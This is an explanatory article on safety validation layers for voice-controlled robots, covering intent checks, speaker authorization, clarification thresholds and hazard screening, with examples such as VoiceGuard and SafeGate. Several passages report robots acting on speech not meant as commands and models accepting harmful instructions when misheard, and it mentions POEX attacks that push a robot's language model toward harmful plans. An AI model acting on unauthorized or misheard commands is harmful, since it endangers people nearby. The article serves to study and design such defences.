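# Safety validation layers in voice-controlled robots: checking intent, physical safety and user authorization

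## How does a spoken command become movement, and where is it checked?

A voice-controlled robot carries out physical tasks that a person requests aloud. The person names a result, and software works out the movements needed. Researchers are building such robots for workbenches, for help at home and for people with limited use of their arms and hands. Wheelchair users with a mounted robotic arm usually drive it by joystick, one axis at a time, and have to switch modes to turn the wrist and again to close the gripper, so saying "bring me the cup" is much easier.

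Connecting speech directly to a motor is also risky. A microphone picks up everyone in the room, as well as the television. Recognition software mistakes words, and requests that a person would understand at once leave out much of what a machine needs. Many designs therefore place a safety validation layer between the software that interprets a command and the software that plans the movement. This layer accepts, questions or rejects each interpreted command. It has to check whether the robot interpreted the speaker correctly, whether the action is physically safe, and whether the speaker is authorized to order it.

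### One command, from microphone to motor

When someone tells a household robot with an arm, "Bring me the kitchen knife," a voice-to-action pipeline turns the sound into movement. *Voice-to-Action Pipelines*, a chapter of an online robotics course, divides this pipeline into six stages: audio input, speech recognition, natural language understanding, safety validation, action planning and execution. Many systems add a small detector at the front that keeps the rest of the pipeline idle until someone says a wake phrase such as "Hey Rudi."

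Speech recognition software then filters noise out of the signal, extracts acoustic features and matches them against known speech patterns to produce a line of text. Some of the words may be wrong, and even an accurate transcript doesn't show who spoke. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2025) write in *VLAS* that transcription can lose information such as the speaker's identity, emotion and intonation.

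Language understanding turns the text into an intent, which is the interpreted request. An intent consists of an action, its object, its place or recipient, and any conditions. Once software writes the intent into fixed fields that a program can check, it is called a structured request. The knife command becomes something like action = bring, object = kitchen knife, recipient = speaker, with no condition ("carefully" would be one). To interpret "me", the robot has to work out which person in the room spoke, so even a robot with no access rules needs some way to locate the speaker before it can deliver the knife.

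The validation layer checks this structured request. If the request passes, the planning stage breaks it into steps (find the knife, reach for it, grasp the handle, carry it, hand it over), and the execution stage sends the motor commands.

The system checks at this point because errors are harder to correct later. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that act on speech, uses the term "commitment boundary" for the point at which a revisable interpretation becomes stored state, a plan or an executable request. Before this boundary, a correction such as "the knife, no, the spoon" changes one field. After it, other parts of the system depend on the first reading, and nobody can undo a physical movement by editing a record. The survey also separates commitment from the end of speech. A pause indicates that the person may have finished talking, but the system may still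 lack enough evidence to act.

Some systems let the speaker mark the end of a command. *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025) describes a robot arm that forwards a command to its planner only when the command ends with the word "execute". "STOP" halts the arm until the user says "OKAY". Three participants each spoke the same 30 commands, and on average the system recognized and forwarded about 98% of them correctly, with occasional errors in longer, multi-step instructions. The closing word addresses the problem of half-finished commands, but it does not check whether a command is sensible or whether the speaker is authorized to give it.

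Other pipelines have no separate validation stage. A student project at the Middle East Technical University (METU) in Ankara lists seven stages that together take under a second: microphone, speech recognition, a parser that produces a typed plan, a camera, software that outlines the objects in the image, a conversion from image positions to robot positions, and the robot commands. A request fails if a field in the typed plan is missing or malformed, but none of the listed stages checks physical safety or permission, so a well-formed request for a knife could still pass.

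### What the layer checks and how it can answer

In *Voice-to-Action Pipelines*, the validation layer validates intent by checking whether the command makes sense in the current context. It also checks safety constraints, confirms that the command comes from an authorized user, and requests clarification when the command is ambiguous. According to the chapter, these checks are needed because voice is an unreliable input. In its example, "Move the box," there may be several boxes, and the speaker hasn't said where or how to move the intended one. The robot must also establish that moving the box will not hurt anyone.

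Actual systems often cover only part of this list. *Voice-to-Action Pipelines* is teaching material that describes what a layer should do but doesn't test one. *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (2026) describes a working layer for a robot arm controlled by a language model. Each action the model proposes must pass three tests before it reaches the motion planner, or it is rejected: the required fields must be present and hold the right types of data, physical parameters such as tilt and duration must lie within set bounds, and the requested object must exist in the scene. These tests are good for catching a language model's mistakes, but none of them checks who gave the instruction, so anyone's request for the knife would pass if there is a knife on the counter.

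A validation layer can respond to a request in four ways. It can execute the request by passing it to the planner. It can clarify by asking for something missing or ambiguous ("Which knife?"), or confirm by asking for a yes to a request that is already complete ("Shall I bring you the kitchen knife?"). It can also refuse, with or without an explanation. The reply to a clarifying question supplies a detail of the request, whereas the reply to a confirming question adds only that the person stands by it. Neither question helps much with permission if the robot accepts a reply from whoever is speaking, because a visitor who should not have the knife can also answer.

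Spoken dialogue systems have long accepted, confirmed or rejected commands based on how confident the recognizer was, but those systems served one person who took turns with them. In *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent in an open room needs a decision layer separate from the model that interprets the speech. This layer would choose whether to act, wait, ask or stay silent. It would wait when the speaker may be about to correct the command, and stay silent when the speech may have been meant for somebody else.

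Their argument has a simple mathematical core. An action is right only if three conditions hold together: the speech was addressed to the agent, the speaker was authorized to request the action, and the agent recovered the words correctly. Let p be the probability that all three hold, given the audio. A right action brings a gain G, a wrong one costs C, and a question costs the user some effort κ. Acting is then worth pG − (1 − p)C on average. Asking is worth G − κ, on the assumption that the answer settles the matter. Acting is the better choice exactly when

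p ≥ 1 − κ / (G + C).

With G = 1 and κ = 0.3, an easily reversed action with a failure loss of 1 needs a probability of at least 0.85, while an irreversible action with a failure loss of 10 needs at least 0.97. Evidence strong enough for the robot to fetch a spoon may therefore be too weak for it to fetch a knife.

The second half of the argument matters more for authorization. Since all three conditions must hold, p can't exceed the probability of the least certain one. Suppose the robot is sure that it heard the knife command correctly and that the speaker was addressing it, but only 60% sure that this speaker may have the knife. Then p is at most 0.6, and a better microphone or recognizer won't raise it. Small doubts about several conditions also combine to lower p. If each condition has a probability of 0.95 and the three are independent, p is about 0.86, just above the threshold for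 the harmless action.

Latif and colleagues tested such a layer on recorded audio. Without it, the agent acted on 41% of speech directed at other people. With it, the agent acted on only 7–10% of that speech and still served 83–85% of valid requests, provided that its clarifying questions succeeded. The agents in these tests called software tools and did not move robot arms, but a robot must also decide whether to act on a given piece of speech.

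### Recognizing a person and granting permission

Speaker identification and speaker verification are easy to confuse. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) describes identification as selecting the best match from a set of candidates, and verification as assessing whether a recording supports a claimed identity, typically by scoring its similarity to speech that the person supplied earlier. An identification system that can only choose among four household members will assign a stranger's voice to one of the four.

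Verification has two error rates. The false acceptance rate is the share of attempts by other people that the system accepts. The false rejection rate is the share of attempts by the enrolled person that it rejects.

Authorization is the decision whether a given person may order a given action in the current circumstances. NIST's *Glossary*, part of the US standards institute's digital identity guidelines, defines "authorize" as "a decision to grant access, typically automated by evaluating a subject's attributes". It separately defines authentication as the process by which people demonstrate that they hold a particular account. Xu and colleagues make the same distinction for voice, where recognizing a speaker provides evidence about who spoke but gives nobody permission to act. In practice, designers often use authentication in place of authorization. Latif and colleagues do this openly.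 In one of their examples of failure, a guest says "Unlock the door" and the agent obeys. Their remedy is a speaker match, which assumes that an enrolled user may request any of the actions in question. They note that the resulting score does not assess permission for a specific action.

Identity and permission are very different, as the same command from four sources can show. Suppose "Bring me the kitchen knife" comes from the robot's owner, a six-year-old who lives in the house, a visitor, and a phone playing a recording of the owner. With clear audio, speech recognition produces the same text each time, and the structured requests differ only in the location of the sound source.

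A voice match alone gives the right result for the owner but could give the wrong one in each of the other cases. The robot should carry out the owner's command, perhaps after confirming it. It should refuse the six-year-old, even if it recognizes the child's enrolled voice. The visitor has no enrolled voice but may be cooking dinner at the owner's invitation, in which case the robot should hand over the knife to someone it cannot identify. With the recording, the voice is the owner's, but the owner has asked for nothing. To catch this, the robot needs liveness detection, which tests whether the sound comes from a person speaking now or from a loudspeaker.

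*From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other embodied AI, gives the traditional distinction between safety, which deals with random faults and unintended hazards, and security, which deals with deliberate adversarial acts. An arm that swings the blade too close to someone's face is a safety problem, while a burglar with a recording is a security problem. The case of the six-year-old fits neither category well, because nobody is attacking the robot and nothing has malfunctioned. The harm would come from the robot following the command exactly.

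The survey defines safety broadly enough to cover both. Under its definition, a safe system stays controllable, interpretable, recoverable and aligned despite faults, attacks, environmental anomalies and errors in its own model. Industrial standards have moved a little in the same direction. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, the safety standard for industrial robots, adds cybersecurity requirements, limited to what affects robot safety, according to ANSI, the American standards body.

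### VoiceGuard: a validation layer on a wheelchair arm

*VoiceGuard* (Xiao and Cossovich, 2026) describes a complete system that is small enough to follow from end to end. The prototype is a low-cost SO-101 robot arm beside a wheelchair tray, with one camera on the wrist and another at a fixed position. Checking is urgent in this setting because the arm moves toward the user's body and the user often cannot push it away.

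A laptop runs a detector for the wake phrase, "Hey Rudi", and no audio leaves the device until the detector fires. The audio then goes to a cloud model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which serves as the router. It receives the raw audio, with no separate speech recognition stage, and returns a call to one of a fixed set of functions. That call becomes a six-field structured request, which Xiao and Cossovich call a packet. For "bring the cup up so I can drink", the router enters the cup as the target and a position at the mouth as the destination. It also names the action module to use, lists the checks that the packet must pass, and adds a transcript so that people can audit the decision. "Bring that" leads to a request for clarification, and a remark to a caregiver should produce no packet.

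The transcript may be unreliable as an audit record because the router that writes it also chooses the function. If the model misinterprets the audio, the transcript and the rest of the packet may match but both be wrong.

A rule-based program, the ToolDispatcher, then applies five checks in this order:

1. The packet calls a supported function and has its fields in the required form.
2. It names one clear target and one clear destination.
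3. The system has a module trained for this task, and the task itself is authorized.
4. The arm's controller is ready to move, the cameras can see the target, and no stop or other interruption is in force.
5. The movement keeps to preset limits on step size, speed and reach.

If an argument is missing or ambiguous, the system asks a question. After any other failure, it rejects the command and the arm does not move. It logs every packet and its outcome. VoiceGuard thus uses three of the four answers, and its design includes no confirming question for requests that are clear but risky.

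The arm's movements come from SmolVLA, a vision-language-action model, which maps camera images and an instruction directly to robot movements. Such models accept free text, which is hard to constrain. Xiao and Cossovich trained a separate SmolVLA module for each pair of target and destination, on 50 demonstrations by a human operator. The system converts each accepted packet into the one fixed sentence that its module learned, so the user's own words never reach the model that moves the arm.

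Stopping takes a different route. A second detector on the laptop is always on, and when it picks up "stop" or "pause" it signals the arm's controller directly. The signal skips the router and the ToolDispatcher and needs no network, so a dropped connection or a confused model cannot block it. (It also leaves open who may give a stop command.)

In preliminary tests, the system responded correctly to 55 of 60 utterances, meaning that it produced the expected packet, asked the expected question, or ignored speech not meant for it. The 60 consisted of ten phrasings for each of four supported requests and 20 utterances that were ambiguous or not directed at the robot. Xiao and Cossovich do not break down the five errors, so it is unclear how many were minor, such as an unnecessary question, and how many were wrong packets that could pass the checks and move the arm. The arm completed 16 of 20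 deliveries, and most of the failures were missed grasps. It halted on all 20 stop commands, with a median of 210 milliseconds between the end of the word and the last movement of a joint. Twenty trials are few for a safety function, since a detector that missed one stop in ten would still catch all 20 about 12% of the time.

The tests reveal little about authorization. The first author spoke all 60 routing commands, so the 55 successes came from one person, who knew the system well. Xiao and Cossovich write that the microphone picks up caregivers' speech as easily as the user's. Their defenses are the wake phrase and the router's judgment of whether a remark was meant for the robot. Both depend only on whether the speaker is addressing the robot. A caregiver who says "Hey Rudi, bring the cup up" is addressing it, and so is a child who has learned the phrase. The third check uses the word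 "authorized", but applies it to the task, and no check they describe compares the voice with an enrolled one. The prototype would refuse the kitchen knife request because it has no trained module for it. If it had that module and the task were permitted, none of the five checks would distinguish the owner from the six-year-old, the visitor or the phone.

Experiments with similar models suggest that the router may not be able to do this reliably by itself, even though it receives the raw sound, including evidence that a transcript would discard. In *Do Audio LLMs Listen Before They Act?*, Zhang, Hu and Sun (2026) tested six audio models on 400 cases in which the same command comes once from the person who opened the session, close to the microphone, and once from a bystander, farther away and after a pause of 0.6 seconds. The model should act on the first and stay silent on the second. The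 best model stayed silent for only 14% of the bystander commands, and it chose the right tool in only about half of the cases where it should have acted. Voice, distance and pause all changed together, so the test does not isolate voice recognition. If anything, this makes the result worse, since the models had three cues and mostly used none. After specific training, one model went from ignoring none of the bystander commands to ignoring 91.3% of them in a held-out part of the same test. VoiceGuard's router was not among the models tested, and its instructions may differ, but the results show that a model that receives the audio does not necessarily use these cues.

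*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight audio model variants on requests that are harmless from an adult, such as how to drill holes in a wall, but spoken in a child's voice. Six of the eight simply answered more than half the time, and GPT-4o-Audio did so every time. The best variant took the child's voice into account in 49.3% of cases. When text models were given the same requests with a written note that the speaker was a child, the safest responded appropriately in 92.5% of cases. The study tested spoken answers rather than robot actions, but it suggests that a robot's designer would do better to have a separate component detect the child and write that fact into the request than to rely on the model to respond to the sound of the voice.

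### When there is no request to read

All of VoiceGuard's checks depend on the packet, but some newer systems have no equivalent. *Audio-Language-Action Models with Direct Speech Conditioning for Robotic Manipulation* (Nan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Speech-π0.5, which maps raw speech to motor commands without a transcript. A speech encoder divides the spoken instruction into 1,500 short frames, and another component compresses these into 32 tokens (the numerical units that such models process). The tokens go directly into a vision-language-action model together with the camera images.

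Speech-π0.5 starts its first action after 109 milliseconds, compared with 324 for a pipeline that transcribes the speech first. It is less accurate, completing 89.2% and 86.0% of tasks on two standard sets of manipulation problems, where the slower pipeline completed about 95% of each. It also produces none of the intermediate output that a validation layer would use, such as an object field to compare with a list of dangerous objects, or a destination field that would prompt a question if left empty. An engineer who later wants to know why the arm reached for the knife has only a sound recording and a series of motor commands, with no readable record of how one led to the other. Xu and colleagues write that in general, when one model does everything, an observer may be unable to distinguish a wrong decision from one that was never made.

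The time saved does not by itself justify removing checks, since transcription accounted for 217 milliseconds, two thirds of the slower pipeline's delay. Latif and colleagues measured under 0.1 milliseconds for their rule-based decision step and 12 milliseconds for speaker verification. A voice check can run on the incoming sound with or without transcription, and VLAS, the earlier speech-driven robot model by Zhao and colleagues, already extracts a voiceprint. VLAS uses it to look up personal facts, so that "pick up my cup" leads to the right cup. The same lookup could return which commands each person is allowed to give, though VLAS uses it to determine which object the robot takes, not whether the robot should take it.

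The other place to check is the proposed action, just before the robot moves. *A runtime that sits between an LLM and physical actuation*, a robotics forum post by Julio, describes a program that compares each action a model proposes with limits declared by the device's integrator and rejects any action outside them, without reading the instruction. A respondent in the thread supported this approach with their own tests, in which rewording an instruction moved a robot's control model out of its safe range in 44 of 50 matched pairs, although the instruction itself never looked unsafe. The number deserves little weight because the comment has no published method, but a filter that reads only the words can still miss an unsafe movement when a model goes directly from words to motion.

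Some versions are less blunt. *ROSA* (2026), a system for running robot models in factories, allows for a second model that uses the camera image and a written safety rule to judge whether the robot's current state or planned action is unsafe. A student project at Carnegie Mellon University derives constraints from the instruction and the scene, then corrects the movement the action model proposes. This is a safety filter, a controller that changes a proposed movement as little as possible to keep it within set limits.

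In the knife example, checks on movement alone would not stop the robot, because it can carry a knife to a six-year-old slowly, handle first, and within every limit on speed, force and reach. A check on the voice alone can decide whether a person may command the robot, but not whether that person may have the knife, because the system produces no request naming the knife before the arm moves. A builder could run a speech recognizer alongside the model to produce such a request, but the validation layer would then be checking the recognizer's interpretation of the sentence, which might differ from the one the arm acts on.

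## How does the robot check that it understood the speaker?

A structured request can have every field filled in and still be wrong. The speech recognizer may get the words wrong, for example by dropping the "don't" from "Don't put the knife in the dishwasher." The request may match several objects, as with "Bring me the knife" in a kitchen that has five, or none, as with "Fetch the bread knife from the bathroom" when there is no knife there. The speaker may also have been talking to someone else, as when one cook says "Pass me the knife" to another and the robot goes to get it.

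These four failures have different warning signs and different remedies. Asking the speaker to repeat the command fixes only the first. If there are five knives, even a very clear repetition of "Bring me the knife" won't tell the robot which one the speaker wants.

### Misheard words

A speech recognizer gives each possible next word, or piece of a word, a probability based on the sound and the words before it. This provides a measure of confidence, which is low when the probability spreads over many candidates, and a list of runner-up transcripts. If the two best candidates are "bring me a knife" and "bring me the knife", the difference rarely matters. But in an example from *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* (2026), an assistant mistakes "fifteen" for "fifty" and sends a package to the wrong house. A validation layer can detect differences that matter by turning each candidate transcript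 into a structured request and checking whether the requests differ.

A system with several recognizers can also compare their outputs. Latif and colleagues score the agreement among N of them as

ρ = 1 + (Σ pⱼ log pⱼ) / log N,

where pⱼ is the share of recognizers that returned version j. The score is 1 when all agree and 0 when no two do. Two votes for "fifteen" against one for "fifty" give about 0.42. In their simulation, weighting each vote by the recognizer's confidence and by how well it copes with the current sound conditions raised the share of correct content from 83.5% to 88.9%, compared with counting all votes equally. They did not confirm this gain on recorded audio.

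A speech recognizer's confidence is a weak signal of error at the distances where a robot has to listen. Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026), in *Ask, Don't Guess*, tested this on recordings of meetings and dinner parties made with both distant and close microphones. Between 16% and 25% of the output from the distant microphones was wrong when compared with the output from the close ones. When at least 70% of warnings had to be right, a standard measure of the recognizer's uncertainty found between 4% and 18.5% of these errors, depending on the recordings. A detector they trained for the purpose found 10% to 49%, so it still missed most of them.

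One detector is trained on pairs of transcripts of the same speech, one noisy and one clean, to predict which words would change if the speaker repeated them in better conditions. The system groups the doubtful words into a stretch and asks the speaker to repeat only that part, quoting the words on either side: "I didn't catch what you said between 'the' and 'knife'. Could you repeat it?" A language model then inserts the answer but can't change anything else in the transcript. This reduced word errors by up to 24%. It can't help with words that sound alike, since the "flour" in "Put it next to the flour" could still be "flower" however clearly the speaker repeats it. A robot with a camera can resolve the ambiguity if it sees a bag of flour on the counter and no flower.

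The seriousness of a speech recognition error depends on which word is wrong, but the usual measure of recognition quality, word error rate, counts all words equally. It is the number of substituted, dropped and added words divided by the number of words spoken. If the speaker says "Do not bring me the knife", omitting either "the" or "not" from the transcript gives an error rate of 17% (one word in six), but omitting "not" makes the robot receive an order to bring the knife.

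Wang, Su and Xiong (2026), in *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, measured how the effect of an automatic speech recognition (ASR) error depends on the kind of word it changes. They took correct transcripts of 210 spoken requests to software tools, changed one thing at a time so that every version had an equally small error, and measured how often a language model still produced the right structured action. Changing an unimportant function word such as "the" lowered accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. Changing a name lowered it by 17.1 points, a number by 21.9 and a negation by 25.7. With the actual output of three recognizers, whose word error rates were fairly low (6.3% to 8.1%), accuracy fell from 82.3% to between 71.9% and 74.9%. The speech was synthetic and the actions were software calls, so the exact figures may not apply to a robot arm, but the ranking of the error types probably does.

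One of their breakdowns covers the 216 cases in which a single change spoiled a correct action. Only a quarter of these produced malformed output or missing or invalid arguments, which a validation layer could catch by checking the form of the request. Nearly half produced a well-formed call to the right tool with a wrong value in it, which a check for missing fields would not catch.

Speech recognizers with good benchmark scores can still mishear people. Pekarek-Rosin, Gachot and colleagues (2025) found in *Talking to Robots* that recognizers with similar scores on standard tests differed a lot in accuracy, bias and how often they invented words. Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues tested 15 commercial models on spoken US street names and found an average error rate of 44%. The resulting errors in routing distance were twice as large for people whose primary language was not English. Households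 also use many names, such as those of their members, rooms and favorite brands. Whoever sets up the robot should test it on those names, in the voices of the people who will use it.

Mishearing can also make a robot less likely to refuse a dangerous request. A text model that rejects such requests works only from the transcript, and a recognition error may change the words that made the request look dangerous. In *When Robots Mishear Us* (2026), Jia and Lemon added simulated recognition errors to two existing sets of tests, SafeAgentBench and POEX. SafeAgentBench has 750 tasks in 10 hazard categories, according to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026); a typical task is to put bread on the stove and turn the stove on. POEX covers attacks that get a robot's language model to produce harmful plans. Jia and Lemon found that recognition errors can lead models to accept and execute harmful instructions.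 Some of these errors preserve a sentence's structure but make it more ambiguous, which makes them hard for a validation layer to detect because the sentence still looks normal.

Their result should be read against an already low rejection rate. In the original SafeAgentBench experiments, which had no recognition errors, the most cautious of eight agents rejected only 10% of the openly hazardous tasks. Better recognition would remove one cause of harmful actions but would not solve the larger problem of clear but dangerous commands.

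### Requests that do not fit the scene

Once the robot has the right words, it has to connect them to actual objects, which roboticists call grounding. The simplest check is to count the objects that match. If one fits, the robot can go ahead. If several fit, it should ask which one the speaker means, and if none does, it should say so. It should also ask about missing details, such as a destination, unless the speaker hasn't finished. In Latif and colleagues' simulation, the agent sometimes acted on words that the speaker then corrected. Waiting for the end of the utterance before any risky action cut the share of such cases from 38.6% to 2.4% but added a delay of 0.44 seconds.

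Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak (2026), in *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning*, describe a fuller check for a home robot that moves between rooms. Before any planning, a language model reads the instruction together with a summary of the robot's map and returns three scores between 0 and 1. The ambiguity score, a, is high when several objects fit. The hallucination score, h, is high when the instruction mentions something that the map doesn't contain. The conflict score, c, is high when the parts exist but don't belong together, such as a refrigerator in a bedroom. The overall risk is

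R = 0.3a + 0.4h + 0.3c.

A fixed set of rules then makes the decision, in this order:

1. Reject if h is above 0.80 or c is above 0.85.
2. Otherwise, ask if a is above 0.40.
3. Otherwise, execute if R is at most 0.30, ask if it is at most 0.70, and reject if it is higher.

The first rule is needed because a weighted sum can hide a serious problem. If someone asks for a bread knife in a home without one, and the scores are h = 0.9 and zero for the rest, R is only 0.36. Without the first rule, the robot would ask for clarification about a knife that doesn't exist. With the published settings, the final rejection in the third rule can never happen, because a request that passes the first two rules has a risk of at most 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.695, just under the limit. The robot therefore rejects requests only on their individual scores and uses the total to choose between acting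 and asking for clarification.

Sobczak and colleagues tested the system on 206 instructions in a simulated apartment and compared it with planners that used the same language model without the risk check. The table gives the number of correct decisions to execute, ask or reject, calculated from their percentages.

| Type of instruction | Total | Language model alone | Language model with map tools | With risk check |
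|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, one destination | 34 | 33 | 34 | 31 |
| Valid, several destinations | 61 | 57 | 48 | 44 |
| Ambiguous | 41 | 32 | 24 | 36 |
| Object does not exist | 40 | 27 | 37 | 33 |
| Parts do not fit together | 30 | 26 | 26 | 29 |
| All | 206 | 175 | 169 | 173 |

Compared with the language model alone, the risk check handled 13 more of the faulty instructions correctly but wrongly held up 15 more of the valid ones. That is two more mistakes overall, but a needless question takes only a few seconds, while a robot that guesses may bring the wrong thing or go to the wrong room. The full system's results on longer instructions are a bigger worry. It produced a completely correct plan for only 26 of the 61 instructions with several destinations, against 49 for the language model alone, so it also lost accuracy on instructions that it had rightly accepted.

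The map in these tests was complete and correct, which a real robot's map rarely is. A bread knife that is missing from the map may be in a closed drawer. The first rule requires the robot to reject the command outright, but it would often be better for the robot to say, "I can't see a bread knife. Where do you keep it?"

### Speech meant for someone else

A wake phrase is the crudest sign that a person is addressing the robot, and it is weak evidence that the sentences that follow are also meant for it. Software can also use the wording, the loudness and direction of the voice, and the amount of echo. Latif and colleagues report that early detectors, each using one kind of evidence, had error rates of 9% to 20% when set to ignore genuine commands as often as they accepted other talk (the "equal error rate"). One smart-glasses system rejected 93.9% of side talk when it used several microphones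 to locate the voice, up from 85.4%.

The sound of speech carries much of the evidence about whether it was meant for the robot. Latif and colleagues had the same audio model judge this once from a recording and once from a transcript. The agent acted on 21.6% of side talk when using the transcript and 7.9% when using the recording. A pipeline that passes only text to its validation layer should therefore run this check on the audio first and attach the result to the request.

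When a robot is unsure whether speech was meant for it, asking "Did you mean me?" can interrupt two people who are talking to each other. Latif and colleagues calculate that asking is better than staying silent when α > κ / (G + M), where α is the probability that the speech was meant for the robot, κ is the effort of a question, G is the benefit of a correct action and M is the harm of ignoring a real request. If G and M are both 1 and κ is 0.3, the threshold is 0.15. They add that designers set a higher threshold in practice because κ leaves out the social awkwardness of questioning a bystander.

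People also say things to a robot that are not orders. *Lost Between Mind, Model Collaboration, and Motion* (2026) records two cases from commercial humanoid robots. A user told a Unitree G1, "No, this explanation is of no use," and the robot's software issued a command to walk. Another user asked an AgiBot X2, "Can you imagine a soft embrace?" and it started its hug action. A detector that checks whether speech is addressed to the robot would have correctly passed both sentences, and both commands were well formed. The G1's language model had produced a question about whether the user meant moving one meter to the left, but a second model turned this into a walking command. A clarifying question can prevent such errors only if the system holds the action until the user answers.

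### When a question is worth asking

Latif and colleagues derive a threshold for choosing between acting and asking. If p is the probability that the robot has interpreted a command correctly, the robot should ask when the expected loss from acting, (1 − p) times the loss from a wrong action, exceeds the loss from asking a question. The loss from a wrong action includes the benefit that the right one would have brought. For example, suppose p is 0.95 and the loss from asking is 1. If the loss from a wrong action is 100, the expected loss from acting is 5, so the robot should ask. If the loss from a wrong action is 10, the expected loss is 0.5, so it should act.

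The rule assumes that p is calibrated, meaning that about 95% of interpretations with a probability of 0.95 are right. Many models are overconfident. If only 85% are right, the expected loss in the second case is 1.5 and the robot should have asked. The rule also assumes that asking always reveals what the speaker meant. Asking is less valuable when people mishear the question, answer vaguely or walk off. In Latif and colleagues' example of an irreversible action, the threshold falls from 0.97 to 0.95 if questions work only 80% of the time and a failed question has no drawback beyond the lost benefit.

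Conformal prediction deals with the first assumption by setting the threshold from past cases, so the model's own probabilities don't have to be accurate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023) applied it to robot planning with a method called KnowNo, which asks for help when more than one option remains.

The designer first collects, say, 99 commands whose correct interpretation is known. Each command's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct interpretation, so a high score means that the model did badly. To allow a 5% error rate, the designer sorts the scores and takes the 95th smallest (in general, the one in position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, for n commands and an error rate of ε). If that score is 0.85, the robot will keep every interpretation with a probability of at least 0.15. For "Put the knife away," the model might give 0.70 to the drawer, 0.22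 to the knife rack and 0.08 to the dishwasher. Two options remain, so the robot asks, "In the drawer or on the rack?" If the drawer had received 0.92, it would have been the only option left and the robot would have acted without asking.

The guarantee is that the surviving options include the right one for at least 95% of new commands on average, provided that these come from the same mix as the original 99. This condition is hard to meet in a home, where a guest with an unfamiliar accent or a noisy dishwasher changes the mix. If the designer calibrated on typed commands, the guarantee covers the interpretation of the text but not speech recognition errors. Because the guarantee is an average, the errors could also all fall on one group of commands, such as those containing "not". The 5% applies to all commands, including those that lead to questions. If the robot acts without asking on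 half of all commands and every error falls in that half, a 5% error rate overall means that 10% of the actions it takes without asking are wrong.

Stricter error limits require more data. With n example commands, the smallest error rate the method can guarantee while still ruling anything out is 1/(n + 1), so a 1% limit requires at least 99 examples. If a failed action is 1,000 times as bad as asking a question, the limit should be about 0.1%, which requires at least 999 examples of comparable commands.

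Later work has tended to move away from a single calibrated threshold. Sobczak and colleagues describe introspective planning, a 2024 method that prompts the model to assess its own uncertainty before it chooses between acting and asking. That method reduced both unsafe and overcautious behavior. Sobczak and colleagues instead use three scores, which make it clearer why the robot stopped. The robot can say that the knife doesn't exist instead of just that it is unsure. But they chose the weights by trial on a small set of examples, and nothing guarantees how often the resulting decisions are right.

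A common objection is that a robot that keeps asking for confirmation will teach people to say yes without listening. Some evidence is reassuring. *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) concludes that confirming questions may not add much to the effort people feel. It recommends explicit confirmation when confidence is low and the task is serious, and accepts occasional mistakes on minor tasks that the person can interrupt. However, people who feel little effort may also be paying little attention. People also tend to miss some errors even when checking is their job. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) found two wrong place names in the best of its automatic transcripts and judged that human checkers would find such errors very hard to notice.

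Under the asking rule, a question can be worthwhile even if people approve some wrong interpretations without noticing. Suppose they miss a fraction r of them. In the case with p = 0.95 and a loss of 100 from a mistake, acting at once has an expected loss of 5. Asking has an expected loss of 1 + 5r, which is lower as long as r is under 0.8. If the loss from a mistake is 30, acting at once has an expected loss of only 1.5, and asking stops being worthwhile once people miss a third of the errors. Inattention is therefore a good reason to drop questions about minor matters, but not questions before dangerous actions. Asking less often should also keep people more alert to the remaining questions.

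The wording of a question matters too. A speaker can't answer "The bread knife or the paring knife?" with an automatic yes. If the robot only needs a yes, it can state its interpretation ("I'll put the knife in the dishwasher") so that the speaker may notice if it missed a "don't". *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) describes a system called LIMP that goes further. It translates an instruction into explicit constraints and a map made for that instruction, which a person can inspect to see what the robot understood.

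A robot can understand a request correctly and still hand a knife to someone who shouldn't have it. If a six-year-old faces the robot and clearly says, "Bring me the bread knife," in a kitchen with only one bread knife, the robot has no reason to ask for clarification.

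## How does the robot judge whether a command is dangerous?

The six-year-old's request for the bread knife contains no threatening words, so software that screens text for harmful language would pass it. *From bits to atoms* points out that an instruction with no explicitly harmful language can still lead to hazardous physical actions. "Put the glass of water on the desk" is harmless unless there is a power strip on the desk. The robot therefore has to consider the action, the object, the room and the people in it together before it moves.

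### From hazard to harm

The ISO standard *Safety of machinery* (ISO 12100, 2010) defines harm as "physical injury or damage to health" and a hazard as a "potential source of harm". A hazardous situation is a "circumstance in which a person is exposed to at least one hazard". A knife in its block is a hazard, carrying it blade first toward someone creates a hazardous situation, and a cut is harm. A validation layer can stop the robot from exposing people to knives, even though it can't remove every knife from the house. The standard defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

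ISO 12100 is a guide for designers, who look for hazards while they develop a machine. That works well for a bench saw, which does the same job every day. A robot that takes spoken requests constantly meets new combinations of object, place and person, so part of the analysis has to wait until someone gives a command.

ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, is closer to the household case. The 2014 edition's contents, as listed by the Finnish standards body SFS, include hazards from robot motion, stress and posture, and incorrect autonomous decisions. The standard also covers pets and property where appropriate (ISO, 2014), while ISO 12100 covers neither. A draft revision, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), gives mental stress its own heading. These lists help designers decide which hazards to look for, but a robot can't determine from them which hazards a particular command involves.

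### SafeGate: a model lists the hazards and fixed rules decide

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, a system that judges whether commands to robots controlled by a language model are dangerous. SafeGate reads commands as text, so in a voice-controlled robot it would run after speech recognition.

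A language model first receives the command, a description of the scene, a profile of the person the robot is serving, and a statement of what the robot can do. It looks for hazards at three levels. At the task level it considers only the command, at the environment level it adds the scene, and at the user level it adds the profile. At each level it considers four types of hazard:

- Physical hazards could injure someone or damage an object.
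- Psychological hazards could frighten someone or violate their privacy or dignity.
- Operational hazards arise when the task exceeds what the robot can safely do or sense.
- Consequential hazards come from the result, such as a box left where someone will trip over it.

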